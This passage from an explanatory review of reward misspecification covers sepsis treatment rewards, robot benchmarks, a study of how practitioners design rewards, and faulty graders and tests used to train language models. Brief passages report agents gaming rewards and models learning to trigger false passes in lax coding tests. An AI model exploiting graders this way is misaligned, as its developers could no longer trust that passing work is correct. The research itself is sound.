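where U is 1 if the SOFA score is above zero and has not changed, and 0 otherwise. Survival then earns 15 points and death costs 15. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) took these weights from a 2017 paper by Raghu and colleagues, and *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) uses them too.

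The same kind of arithmetic used on the driving rewards reveals a fault in this one. According to *Agentifying Patient Dynamics*, the tanh function is there to stop the intermediate rewards from outweighing survival. But tanh levels off at 1, so a large jump in lactate is penalised little more than a moderate one. Suppose one patient's lactate stays at 2 millimoles per litre, while another's jumps to 6 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four. The first patient's lactate term is zero throughout. The second loses 2 × tanh(4) = 2.0 points and then gains 4 × 2 × tanh(1) = 6.1. If nothing else differs, the patient who got worse and recovered scores about 4 points more than the stable patient, which is over a quarter of the reward for survival.

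The formula's first term has a smaller fault of the same kind. A patient whose SOFA score stays at 5 for twelve steps loses 0.3 points, while one whose score swings between 5 and 6 loses nothing, because the rises and falls cancel out.

As with the dust robot's flap, both faults reward changing something and then changing it back, which leaves things no better than before. The reward functions as written therefore rank some outcomes wrongly, but this does not show that any trained policy provokes spikes in lactate, since the available treatments may give it no way to do so.

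The SOFA score also partly measures the treatment. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that its cardiovascular component depends on the vasopressor dose. A policy might therefore improve the score by giving less of the drug, even if the patient's circulation has not recovered.

In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used records of 25,370 intensive care stays to compare three common rewards with several measures of how patients fared. They also tested their own reward, based on a language model's grades of discharge summaries from 1 (rapid death) to 5 (good recovery). The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures put patients in the same order, −1 when the order is reversed, and 0 when the measures are unrelated. A good reward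 should have a positive correlation in the first column and negative ones in the other two.

| Reward | Days without organ support | Time to recover from shock | Vasopressor use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| SOFA, lactate and survival | 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| Vital signs and survival | 0.22 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Learned from discharge summaries | 0.48 | −0.22 | −0.30 |

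The first two rewards are almost unrelated to how quickly patients recover from shock. Adding SOFA and lactate to the survival reward weakened all three correlations, although it should have made the reward more informative.

These figures describe patients whom doctors had already treated, and the sickest tended to do badly regardless of treatment, so the figures cannot show what would happen if a policy maximised each reward. The survival-only reward has a correlation of −0.64 with deaths in hospital. The correlation should be −1 if both counted the same deaths, so the two presumably define death differently.

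Some researchers count deaths within 90 days, while Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, count only deaths before the patient leaves intensive care, because they argue that a policy penalized for a death 60 days after discharge might learn that discharging a stable patient was a mistake. But under their definition, a patient who leaves intensive care and dies on an ordinary ward the next day counts as a success. They also report that no guidelines exist for designing clinical rewards, and that designers choose the measurements and weights largely ad hoc.

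### Rewards that disagree with each other

In medicine, the true objective is often impossible to measure, but researchers can still detect some errors in reward functions. If two reward functions rank the same two policies in opposite orders, at least one of them is wrong, even if it's unclear which.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) trained sepsis treatment policies on several rewards that seemed reasonable in advance. The short-term reward was the hour-by-hour change in a patient's predicted risk of dying within 30 days. The long-term rewards combined survival over a year with the SOFA score at the end of the stay, each weighting the two differently. Policies trained on any of the long-term rewards gave high doses of fluid more often than the policy trained on the short-term one, and under one weighting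 the policy gave the maximum dose 40% of the time.

Part of this variation does not come from the choice of reward, because the policies also differed when Lu and colleagues repeated the training with the same reward and a different random starting point. They differed especially in their use of vasopressors, and the long-term rewards made this instability worse. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* notes a problem with the short-term reward, which relies on a patient's predicted risk of death. That prediction depends on how doctors usually treat such patients, but the new policy is meant to treat them differently.

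A larger experiment kept the policies fixed and changed the reward used to judge them. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) trained 69,120 models to adjust ventilators, using records of 1,118 intensive-care admissions for Covid-19. Their reward had an immediate part, based on measures of lung function, and a final part, based on survival, length of stay and where the patient went after discharge. They wanted to improve patients' quality of life, but they had too little data from after discharge, so they used length of stay as a proxy.

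Nobody knew how much weight each part of the reward deserved, so Roggeveen and colleagues tried six weightings, from 0.25 to 8. They trained models with and without a safety restriction on how far a policy could change the settings at once, which produced 138,240 policies. Of these, 17,182 looked good under the weighting they had been trained on. When the researchers judged those policies by the other five weightings, 44% of them, or about 7,600, were suboptimal.

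Some disagreement was inevitable because the heaviest weighting was 32 times the lightest, and all the scores were estimates from old records. This figure is therefore not a rate of wrong rewards, but it does mean that a policy's success under one weighting is weak evidence of its quality unless someone can defend that weighting. Zhao (2026) argues in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that researchers should make sensitivity to the reward a primary analysis. If small changes in the reward produce very different policies, Zhao writes, a study has "discovered a specification problem, not selected a winner".

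Zhao's review also describes problems with other common healthcare rewards. Rewarding short stays can encourage premature discharge. Rewarding patients' adherence to treatment ignores whether the treatment helps them, and rewarding the number of patients seen can conflict with continuity of care. The review argues that these problems could occur but does not measure how often they do.

### Robots in simulation

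Most reinforcement learning researchers never design a reward function. Roy (2024) explains in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they usually report results on established benchmarks that come with one, and that choosing a reward function becomes decisive only in real applications. A fault in a popular benchmark's reward can therefore affect many papers whose authors didn't choose it.

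*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) provides some evidence about such rewards. It introduces BIRD, a system for comparing methods in which a language model writes a reward function, a simulated robot trains on it, and the model revises it based on the result. To check whether high-scoring policies behaved well, two of the paper's authors watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated how fully the robot completed its task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked.

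The humanoid results were the worst. The benchmark's reward for walking multiplies scores for upright posture, a speed close to one metre per second, and low effort. The crawling reward is similar but requires a low posture inside a tunnel. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Most of the other humanoid policies looked just as bad, with 70 of 73 ratings for naturalness at the bottom of the scale. The top nine therefore show that a high reward does not guarantee good behaviour, but not that it makes behaviour worse.

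The researchers then tested whether the learning algorithm had caused the odd movements. They wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned comparable rewards. This is stronger evidence against the reward function, because no learning was involved. Rocking in place is neither walking nor crawling, so it is a failure even if a robot doesn't need to move like a person.

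Another policy controlled a robot arm that scratches a patient's itch. It earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reward includes terms for contact force, so the problem was not simply that force had been left out. The same policy scored poorly on a separate reward in the benchmark that is meant to represent human preferences.

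On simpler tasks, scores and ratings agreed much better:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Rank correlation between score and completion rating |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | A robot arm presses buttons, opens drawers and so on | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | Simple simulated bodies move or balance | 0.57 |
| Assistax | A robot arm helps a patient | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | A humanoid walks or crawls | 0.26 |

The score is the benchmark's reward only in the last row. In the other rows, it is a separate measure of success, such as whether the button went down. The low figure for Assistax may also be due more to the raters than to the score, because the raters often could not tell from the video whether the tool was touching the patient, and they gave higher marks than the benchmark did.

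The study is small, with two raters who are both authors. On the clips that both rated, they agreed fairly well about completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less well about naturalness (0.54). Across all the benchmarks, 11 of the 75 clips rated high for completion (15%) were rated low for naturalness. The researchers chose clips to cover a range of scores, so this percentage does not estimate how often robots succeed in an unnatural way.

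*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also measured how much the rewards written by language models differed from the benchmarks' own. On Meta-World, closeness to the benchmark's reward was almost uncorrelated with how well the trained policy performed (−0.08). Quite different reward functions for the same task can therefore train equally successful robots, so a difference between two functions is not in itself a sign of a mistake.

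### Tasks where the reward is the objective

In Go, a reward of one point per win is the true objective if the designer only wants a program that wins. A reward for the margin of victory would be a proxy, and could favour risking a safe win for a larger one. The same is true of chess if a draw counts as half a point, as it does in tournaments. Lu and colleagues mention another advantage of games, that anyone can test a trained policy by letting it play, whereas testing a treatment policy on patients may be unsafe.

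Outside games, finding a reward that matches the objective exactly takes more care. In Meta-World's drawer-opening task, the success signal shows whether the drawer is open, but a run counts as a success if the signal comes on at any step. A robot can therefore open the drawer and slam it shut, and the run still counts as a success. Survival is also easy to record, but a reward based on it gives the same score to a patient who recovers fully and one who leaves hospital with severe lasting damage.

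Even when a correct reward exists, designers may add shaping to it because successes are too rare to learn from. Potential-based shaping is one safe way to do this. The designer gives every state a value Φ and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to s′. Over a run, each state's value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the values at the two ends, much as in the calculation for queues. With suitable values at the end of a run, the best policy stays the same. The change in lactate would have been safe in this sense if the designers had left out tanh and discounted it in the right way.

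But the guarantee also preserves the original reward's faults. Xu and colleagues point out that the guarantee is useful only if the original reward already defines ideal behaviour. Winning does this in Go, but they do not think survival does in intensive care, and they deliberately change the best policy by penalising each treatment.

### Whether driving is worse than average

Abouelazm and colleagues describe driving as having objectives that partly conflict and differ in priority. Each additional objective needs another weight, which the designer can get wrong. Safety makes the weights even harder to set, because only a very large crash penalty rules out reckless driving.

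Other applications can avoid that second problem by keeping safety out of the reward. At a real junction, the signal controller enforces minimum green times and safe gaps between phases, whatever action the trained policy selects. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues left accidents out of their rewards for this reason. In medicine, Zhao similarly recommends against representing forbidden treatments only by large penalties, because other gains can outweigh a penalty. So the poor results for risk tolerance in driving may not apply to systems with a separate safety mechanism.

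In other respects driving is an easy case. People agree that a crash is worse than staying parked, the outcome of a trip is clear within minutes, and designers can watch a simulated car and correct a reward that makes it misbehave. Clinical researchers, by contrast, disagree about which deaths to count, may have to wait months for the outcomes that matter most, and cannot try out a policy on patients to see whether the reward was sound. There is no reason to expect their rewards to be better than those for driving, and the common sepsis formula suggests that at least some are not.

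The humanoid benchmark is also evidence against complexity being the main cause of misspecification. Its walking reward covers posture, speed and effort for one robot, with no traffic, passengers or laws to consider, yet hopping backwards still receives a high reward.

However, the comparisons outside driving are not a fair sample. Researchers are more likely to study a reward they already suspect is flawed, and in several of these papers they propose a replacement, which gives them an interest in finding fault with the usual reward. The comparisons show that wrong rankings and missing attributes occur well beyond driving, but they cannot show what share of rewards have these problems.

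An audit of another field would also have to choose between counting papers and counting distinct reward functions. Papers have reused the sepsis formula since 2017 without changing its weights, so a count of papers would include its faults once for each paper that uses it, while a count of reward functions would include them only once.

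## How often experienced designers get the reward wrong

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a task with a known true objective. Sixteen of them (53%) submitted a reward that did not encode that objective. An audit of published reward functions would miss any such mistakes that were never published.

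Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two American universities, all of whom had designed a reward in the past year. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their latest reward by trial and error, a habit Knox and colleagues also found among driving researchers. Eighteen judged their rewards by watching the agent after training. Only two scored example trajectories, the kind of check that exposed the driving rewards that score a crash higher than a parked car.

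Seven of the 24 designers (29%) had noticed an agent exploiting a loophole and had changed the reward to close it. The figure excludes any loopholes they missed. It fits the suspicion that trial and error removes many of the worst loopholes before publication.

### A grid with food and water

In the experiment, an agent lives for 200 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Walls block some moves. At each step the agent can move, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty, and it prevents hunger for one step. After drinking, the agent has a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again. The true objective is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so it should eat until it gets thirsty, walk to the water, drink and return to the food.

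A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Participants had an hour to choose the numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings. They could train agents, watch them and try again. The ten people whose agents ate the most would each win $10.

Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward. They counted the reward as valid if an agent following that policy ate as much as one following the best policy for the true objective. Because they calculated the policy directly, an unlucky training run could not have caused a failure.

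| Reward is valid when food and water are | 6 × 6 grid | 4 × 4 grid | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| as close as possible | 10 of 12 | 15 of 18 | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| as far apart as possible | 4 of 12 | 10 of 18 | 14 of 30 (47%) |

The first 12 participants struggled so much that Booth and colleagues switched to a smaller grid for the rest.

The participants could have used the true objective as their reward, giving 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of the participants added shaping. Half of them identified a specific fault at least once before changing their reward, but others were guessing. Participant P28 reasoned about three of the four numbers and said of the last, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value."

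### The agent that never leaves the water

Most participants (83%) chose their reward values by asking how good it is to be in each state. P25, for example, reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be only hungry than only thirsty. This ranks the states sensibly, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards over a whole run, which also depends on how long it spends in each state.

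P25 gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Suppose that the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance in the smaller grid, and that the agent has just drunk. If it stays and keeps drinking, it earns about 0.3 per step. Walking to the food also earns 0.3 per step, so the outward journey costs nothing. At the food it can eat for about ten steps, on average, before it becomes thirsty. Compared with staying at the water, this gains

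10 × (1 − 0.3) = 7 points.

The agent must then walk back nine steps, both hungry and thirsty, which loses

9 × (0.3 − (−1)) = 11.7 points.

A successful trip therefore leaves the agent 4.7 points worse off than staying would. Most trips fail, because the chance of reaching the food before becoming thirsty is only 0.9⁹, or 39%, so the best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat.

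If the food is only three steps away, the walk back costs 3.9 points and the trip is worthwhile. This is how a reward can be valid in one layout and invalid in another. The same calculation for other rewards, again with food and water nine steps apart, gives:

| Reward | Hungry and thirsty | Only hungry | Only thirsty | Neither | Gain from eating | Cost of walking back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
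| True objective | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| P25 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 | 7 | 11.7 |
| P23 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 4.95 |
| Best reward in a 2009 study | −0.05 | −0.01 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 0.36 |

Under P23's reward, staying at the water and looking for food earn almost the same, and the trips on which the agent gets thirsty too early decide which earns more. Booth and colleagues confirmed that this reward is valid when food and water are in adjacent corners and invalid when they are in opposite ones. P23 had told the experimenter that a positive reward for being only hungry was a bad idea, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Only 30% of the participants made a remark of this kind. Yet the reward P23 submitted gives 0.5 for that state, so knowing about the problem did not prevent the mistake.

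The last row shows that shaping can be safe. Earlier researchers found this reward by searching through many candidates. It also treats thirst as worse than hunger alone, but the difference is so small that the walk back hardly matters.

The driving rewards that give a crash a higher score than staying parked have much the same fault, because the small rewards for progress add up to more than the collision penalty.

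### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Trial and error can also overfit a reward to the algorithm used in the trials. To see how common this is, Booth and colleagues assembled 5,196 candidate rewards for the same task, excluding some that obviously could not encode it. They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state, and ranked the rewards by how much the agents ate. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again.

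They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Setting changed | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
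| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |

The learning rate controls how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates. Even a tau of 0.12 means that the two rankings agree on only about 56% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

Some of this disagreement must be chance, since each average comes from only ten agents. But Booth and colleagues retrained agents 1,000 times on some of the rewards, and large differences remained. Converted into steps without hunger per 200-step run, averaged over the whole of training, their results include these:

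| Reward (both, only hungry, only thirsty, neither) | Discount 0.99 | Discount 0.8 | Discount 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5 | 49 | 54 | 50 |
| −0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5 | 50 | 41 | 5 |
| −1, −1, 0, 1 | 30 | – | 49 |
| −1, −1, −1, 0.1 | 6 | 47 | – |

The second reward, for example, makes being only hungry (−0.1) slightly worse than being hungry and thirsty (−0.05). With a discount factor of 0.99, the prospect of food easily outweighs this difference. With a discount factor of 0.5, a meal ten steps away has a weight of about 0.001, so the agent has almost no reason to drink. A reward that is valid with one discount factor can therefore be invalid with another, because the discount factor affects which behaviour the reward favours. The learning rate affects only how easily the agent learns.

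The first reward did well with all three discount factors. It depends only on hunger, which makes it the true objective on a different scale. Booth and colleagues ran 18 tests of whether the best reward for one setting beat the top rewards from another. It did in 16, and in the other two it failed to beat the hunger-only reward. With the faster learning rate, though, a shaped reward did better than the hunger-only one (38 steps against 27). Still, the result suggests that designers risk less overfitting if they stay close to the true objective, at least when the algorithm can learn from it.

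The participants overfitted too. Booth and colleagues trained three standard algorithms on every reward tried by the 22 people who had tested several and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. In the most striking example, participant P20 discarded a reward that gave 28 steps without hunger per run with one algorithm and submitted a reward that gave 0.2 with the same algorithm.

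The 68% is probably too high. A reward counted as "much better" if it led by 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training runs, or four steps per run, averaged over ten agents. Averages of ten can be off by far more than that. In a related test, one reward scored 232,055 with ten agents but about 139,000 when Booth and colleagues repeated the training thirty times. A fall was likely because they had picked that reward for its extreme first result. But looking for any discarded reward that wins with any of three algorithms also picks out lucky results. When they averaged over the three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 people (46%) had overfitted.

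Overfitting also occurs in Lunar Lander, a more complex standard test problem in which agents learn to land a simulated spacecraft. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) varied one reward weight and one setting of the algorithm at a time, with 100 values of each. The best weight for distance from the landing pad depended strongly on the algorithm's settings, while the best weight for tilting hardly changed. In a task with a walking humanoid, one algorithm scored 3,273 with the default weights and settings, 5,284 after a search over the weights, 4,881 after a search over the settings and 6,033 after a search over both. Searching over both improved significantly on the defaults in two of the four tasks.

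A reward tuned to one algorithm does little harm when used only with that algorithm, but if other researchers reuse it to compare algorithms, it may favour the one it was tuned for. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to state the task and one to help a particular algorithm learn it.

### From a one-hour exercise to a real project

The 53% figure comes from 30 people on one toy task. All but one were students, including seven undergraduates. Even if they had been a random sample of designers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 70%.

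An hour is also very short. A professional team would have weeks to find a reward's failures, and colleagues to review the numbers. Each agent lived in a single random layout, and only a third of the possible layouts put food and water in opposite corners, the case that most often exposed a bad reward. Someone who trained four agents therefore had a one in five chance of never seeing that case. The prize was also for an agent that ate a lot, not for a reward that worked in every layout.

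But in other ways the exercise was far easier than a real project. The participants knew the true objective exactly, had only four numbers to set, and could have copied the objective straight into the reward, which designers of a sepsis treatment or a self-driving car cannot do. More time doesn't necessarily help, since researchers have reused the faulty sepsis formula for years.

The exercise therefore cannot show what share of rewards in working systems are wrong. It does show that people trained in reinforcement learning often make a mistake they could catch with a few lines of arithmetic. The failure rate was higher on the larger grid (8 of 12) than on the smaller one (8 of 18), where the walks are shorter, but the groups are too small to conclude much from the difference.

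### Tools for checking a reward

Several research groups have since built tools to catch such mistakes before training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) proposed the trajectory alignment coefficient, which is Kendall's tau between a person's ranking of some behaviours and the reward's ranking of them. The paper illustrates it with the example from Knox's slides in which a car that crashes on one trip in ten scores above a parked car. Adding a car that always completes its trip and one that always crashes makes four behaviours, or six pairs. Most people would rank the parked car above the car that sometimes crashes, but would order the other five pairs the same way as the reward, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

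Eleven practitioners compared rewards for the food-and-water task with and without the coefficient. Each saw a ranking of 12 runs and had to choose which of two rewards matched it better. Without the coefficient, they chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. With it, they chose that reward 93% of the time, or 95% when they also saw a chart of the two rankings.

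These gains are large, but the researchers chose pairs of rewards that were likely to mislead, including some that scored states by their immediate appeal. They also ranked the runs by the true objective, which avoided the time and possible mistakes of ranking by hand.

In a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to tune the eight weights of a Lunar Lander reward. All 11 saw 15 pairs of video clips, an expert's preference for each pair, and the return that their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The six also reported a 30% lower workload, but they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared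 with 50 for the other group.

With such small groups, the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The 20% success rate has a standard error of 20 percentage points. With five people, that is possible only if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. Four failures out of five is a higher failure rate than in the grid experiment, although these participants could not train an agent to test their weights, as designers normally would.

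Another approach is to ask for preferences first and calculate the weights from the answers. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* takes this approach and guarantees a manageable number of questions, but reports no test with users. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, did test a similar method. It uses a discussion between two language models to choose a few measurable quantities, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of a lockdown. It then generates pairs of outcomes, collects a preference for each pair, and fits the weights to those preferences.

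The researchers tested the method on simulated pandemic control, insulin dosing and traffic, with another language model answering the questions from a written description of the objective. In the insulin task, when the objective was to minimise health risks, the method's reward had an alignment coefficient of 0.85 with the true reward, compared with 0.27 for a reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description. But for one of the two traffic objectives, the directly written reward scored 0.27 and the method's reward scored about zero. The researchers have not yet tried the method with human stakeholders, who may find it hard to judge invented outcomes that could never happen.

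P25's reward would still pass a check that used only layouts with food and water close together. An older tool, *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), addresses this by proposing new test environments in which the current reward might lead to bad behaviour. In its driving example, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, which a designer looking for difficult cases would probably have skipped. That evaluation used a simulated designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) instead lets people write a separate reward for each environment and then infers what they want overall.

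*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices for systems that automate trial and error by having a language model write and revise the reward, and found that only four clearly helped. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that agents gamed the rewards produced by two such systems in 10.4% and 4.7% of cases.

There is little evidence about human users in this field. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of methods, published between 2012 and 2024, that learn rewards from people's preferences. The review found that researchers had tested fewer than half of these methods on people other than themselves.

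## Faulty tests and graders used to train language models

To train a language model to write code or solve maths problems, developers give it a task, let it make several attempts, and use a grader to mark each attempt as a pass or a fail. The grader may compare the final answer with an answer key, run the submitted code against a set of tests, or use a second language model to judge the attempt. The mark is the reward, so developers rarely have to weigh up separate terms such as progress and collisions.

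The grader is therefore the reward function, and a grader that gives wrong marks is a misspecified reward. Misspecification is easier to count here than in driving or medicine, because an auditor can check the grader's marks on work known to be right or wrong. A grader can give a false pass, which rewards wrong work, or a false failure, which punishes correct work.

### What each error does to training

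*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors. Most of these studies use a training method that makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the average for attempts at the same task, and less likely if it is below.

Suppose that a model makes eight attempts at a programming task and two are correct. The table shows each attempt's reward minus the average of the eight. (The usual method also divides by the spread of the rewards, which does not change the signs.)

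| Attempt | Accurate grader | One false failure | One false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, usual method | +0.75 | +0.875 | +0.625 |
| Correct, unusual method | +0.75 | −0.125 | +0.625 |
| Wrong, misses a rare case | −0.25 | −0.125 | +0.625 |
| Wrong in other ways (five attempts) | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.375 |

The false failure causes training to discourage the unusual but correct program as much as the wrong ones. If the grader rejected both correct programs, all eight attempts would score zero and the model would learn nothing from the task. With the false pass, training encourages the program that misses a rare case as much as the two correct ones. If such programs are easier to write than correct ones, the model can end up writing mostly those.

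When errors strike at random, their combined effect is simple to calculate. Let a be the chance that wrong work passes and b the chance that correct work fails. Correct work then earns 1 − b on average and wrong work earns a, so the difference between them is

J = 1 − a − b

With a = 10% and b = 20%, J is 0.7, so the reward separates right from wrong work 70% as strongly as a perfect grader's would. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, the grader rewards wrong work more than right work.

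The errors in real tests and graders are often not random. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas a false pass that the model can learn to trigger can make training stall or collapse, even if it is rare at first. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the errors are false passes or false failures.

### Answer checkers and model judges

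These are some of the error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected. MATH-500 is a set of 500 maths problems, and a rubric is a list of criteria for marking longer answers.

| Grader | Material | False passes | False failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that compare final answers | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Specialised maths scoring model | Correct and deliberately corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |
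| Weak language model with a rubric | Medical answers | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak language model with a rubric | Science answers | 19.8% | 4.4% |

Graders that use fixed rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 where the key has 1/2. In one comparison, they accepted between 86% and 93% of correct maths answers on average, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. Acceptance also depends on the settings. Four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. Researchers produced those rewrites to test the checkers, so the figures are not error rates on ordinary output.

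Another study found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. The false failure rate, which is the share of correct answers that are rejected, could be much lower. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly and a checker rejects all the wrong answers, it would only have to reject about 16% of the correct ones to produce the same 38.5% figure.

Language models used as judges tend to be lenient, though the maths scoring model in the table is an exception. Some judges pass responses that contain no answer. Their average rates of doing so ranged from 6.0% for OpenAI's o1 to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, both now old models.

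Nearly all these rates come from fixed collections of answers, but in training the answers change as the model improves. One model judge, working without an answer key, caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models and only 17% from stronger ones. Nobody has directly measured how much this matters in training.

### Tests for programming contests

CodeContests is a public dataset that researchers use to train models on competitive programming. Contest websites keep their official tests secret, so the dataset's builders produced many of their own by altering existing test inputs. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), the extra tests and some filtering cut the estimated rate of false passes from 62% to 4%.

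But altering an input at random can break the rules of the problem, for example by supplying a zero where the problem promises a positive number. A correct program may then crash or give a meaningless answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran the tests on solutions already known to be correct, and at least some of these solutions failed on 35 of 122 problems.

*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did the same on a much larger scale, with 1.72 million contest submissions for 10,166 problems. The dataset's builders had created many false failures in removing false passes. For more than 4,000 problems, or about 40%, the tests rejected at least nine in ten correct submissions. Only 67.1% of the test inputs obeyed the rules of their problem. The dataset also could not accept alternative answers to problems with more than one correct answer.

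Wang and colleagues wrote better tests, then trained a model on the old tests and another on the new ones. The new tests raised the success rate from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium-difficulty problems and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. These gains are modest given how faulty the old tests were, probably because the training method discards any task on which all attempts get the same mark. The model therefore learns nothing false from a test that fails every attempt, though the computing time is wasted.

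### Tests from real software projects

SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks taken from public software projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix. It passes if its repair satisfies the project developers' tests, which it cannot see. The original set had so many unfair tests that OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each one, and in 2024 released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

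This careful selection still left many faults. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI re-examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious problems in 59.4%:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct repair need not have | 35.5% |
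| Tests check for features that the description never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one task, for example, the tests look for a function by a name that appears nowhere in the description.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests cause failures, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the 500, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The selection also makes the audit a poor way to find false passes, because models tend to pass tasks with lax tests.

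*UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench Verified and found 26 tasks (5.2%) where the original tests were too weak. Of the 584 repairs that had passed on those tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. According to *SWE-ABS* (2026), the developers' tests can miss errors because they never run some of the changed code, or because they run it without checking everything it should do. A repair can also include an unnecessary change that is faulty. Such changes explain 36.4% of the repairs that *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) classed as certainly incorrect.

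Deliberately searching for wrong repairs gives a much higher figure. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which an automated attacker found a repair known to be wrong that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. This is compatible with the 5.2% figure, which counts only tasks where coding systems had already submitted a wrong repair that passed.

In the same research, a language model wrote extra tests to close such gaps, but 61.9% of the time its tests were defective and rejected even the official fix. As with CodeContests, tests added to stop a grader from accepting wrong solutions made it reject correct ones.

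OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after auditing the benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The two reviews differed most over tests that let incomplete work pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agents.

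OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. The best models pass 80.3% of the benchmark, so even if they pass every sound task, they must also pass at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests could explain some of these passes, and so could models having seen the official solutions in their training data.

### Auditing many benchmarks at once

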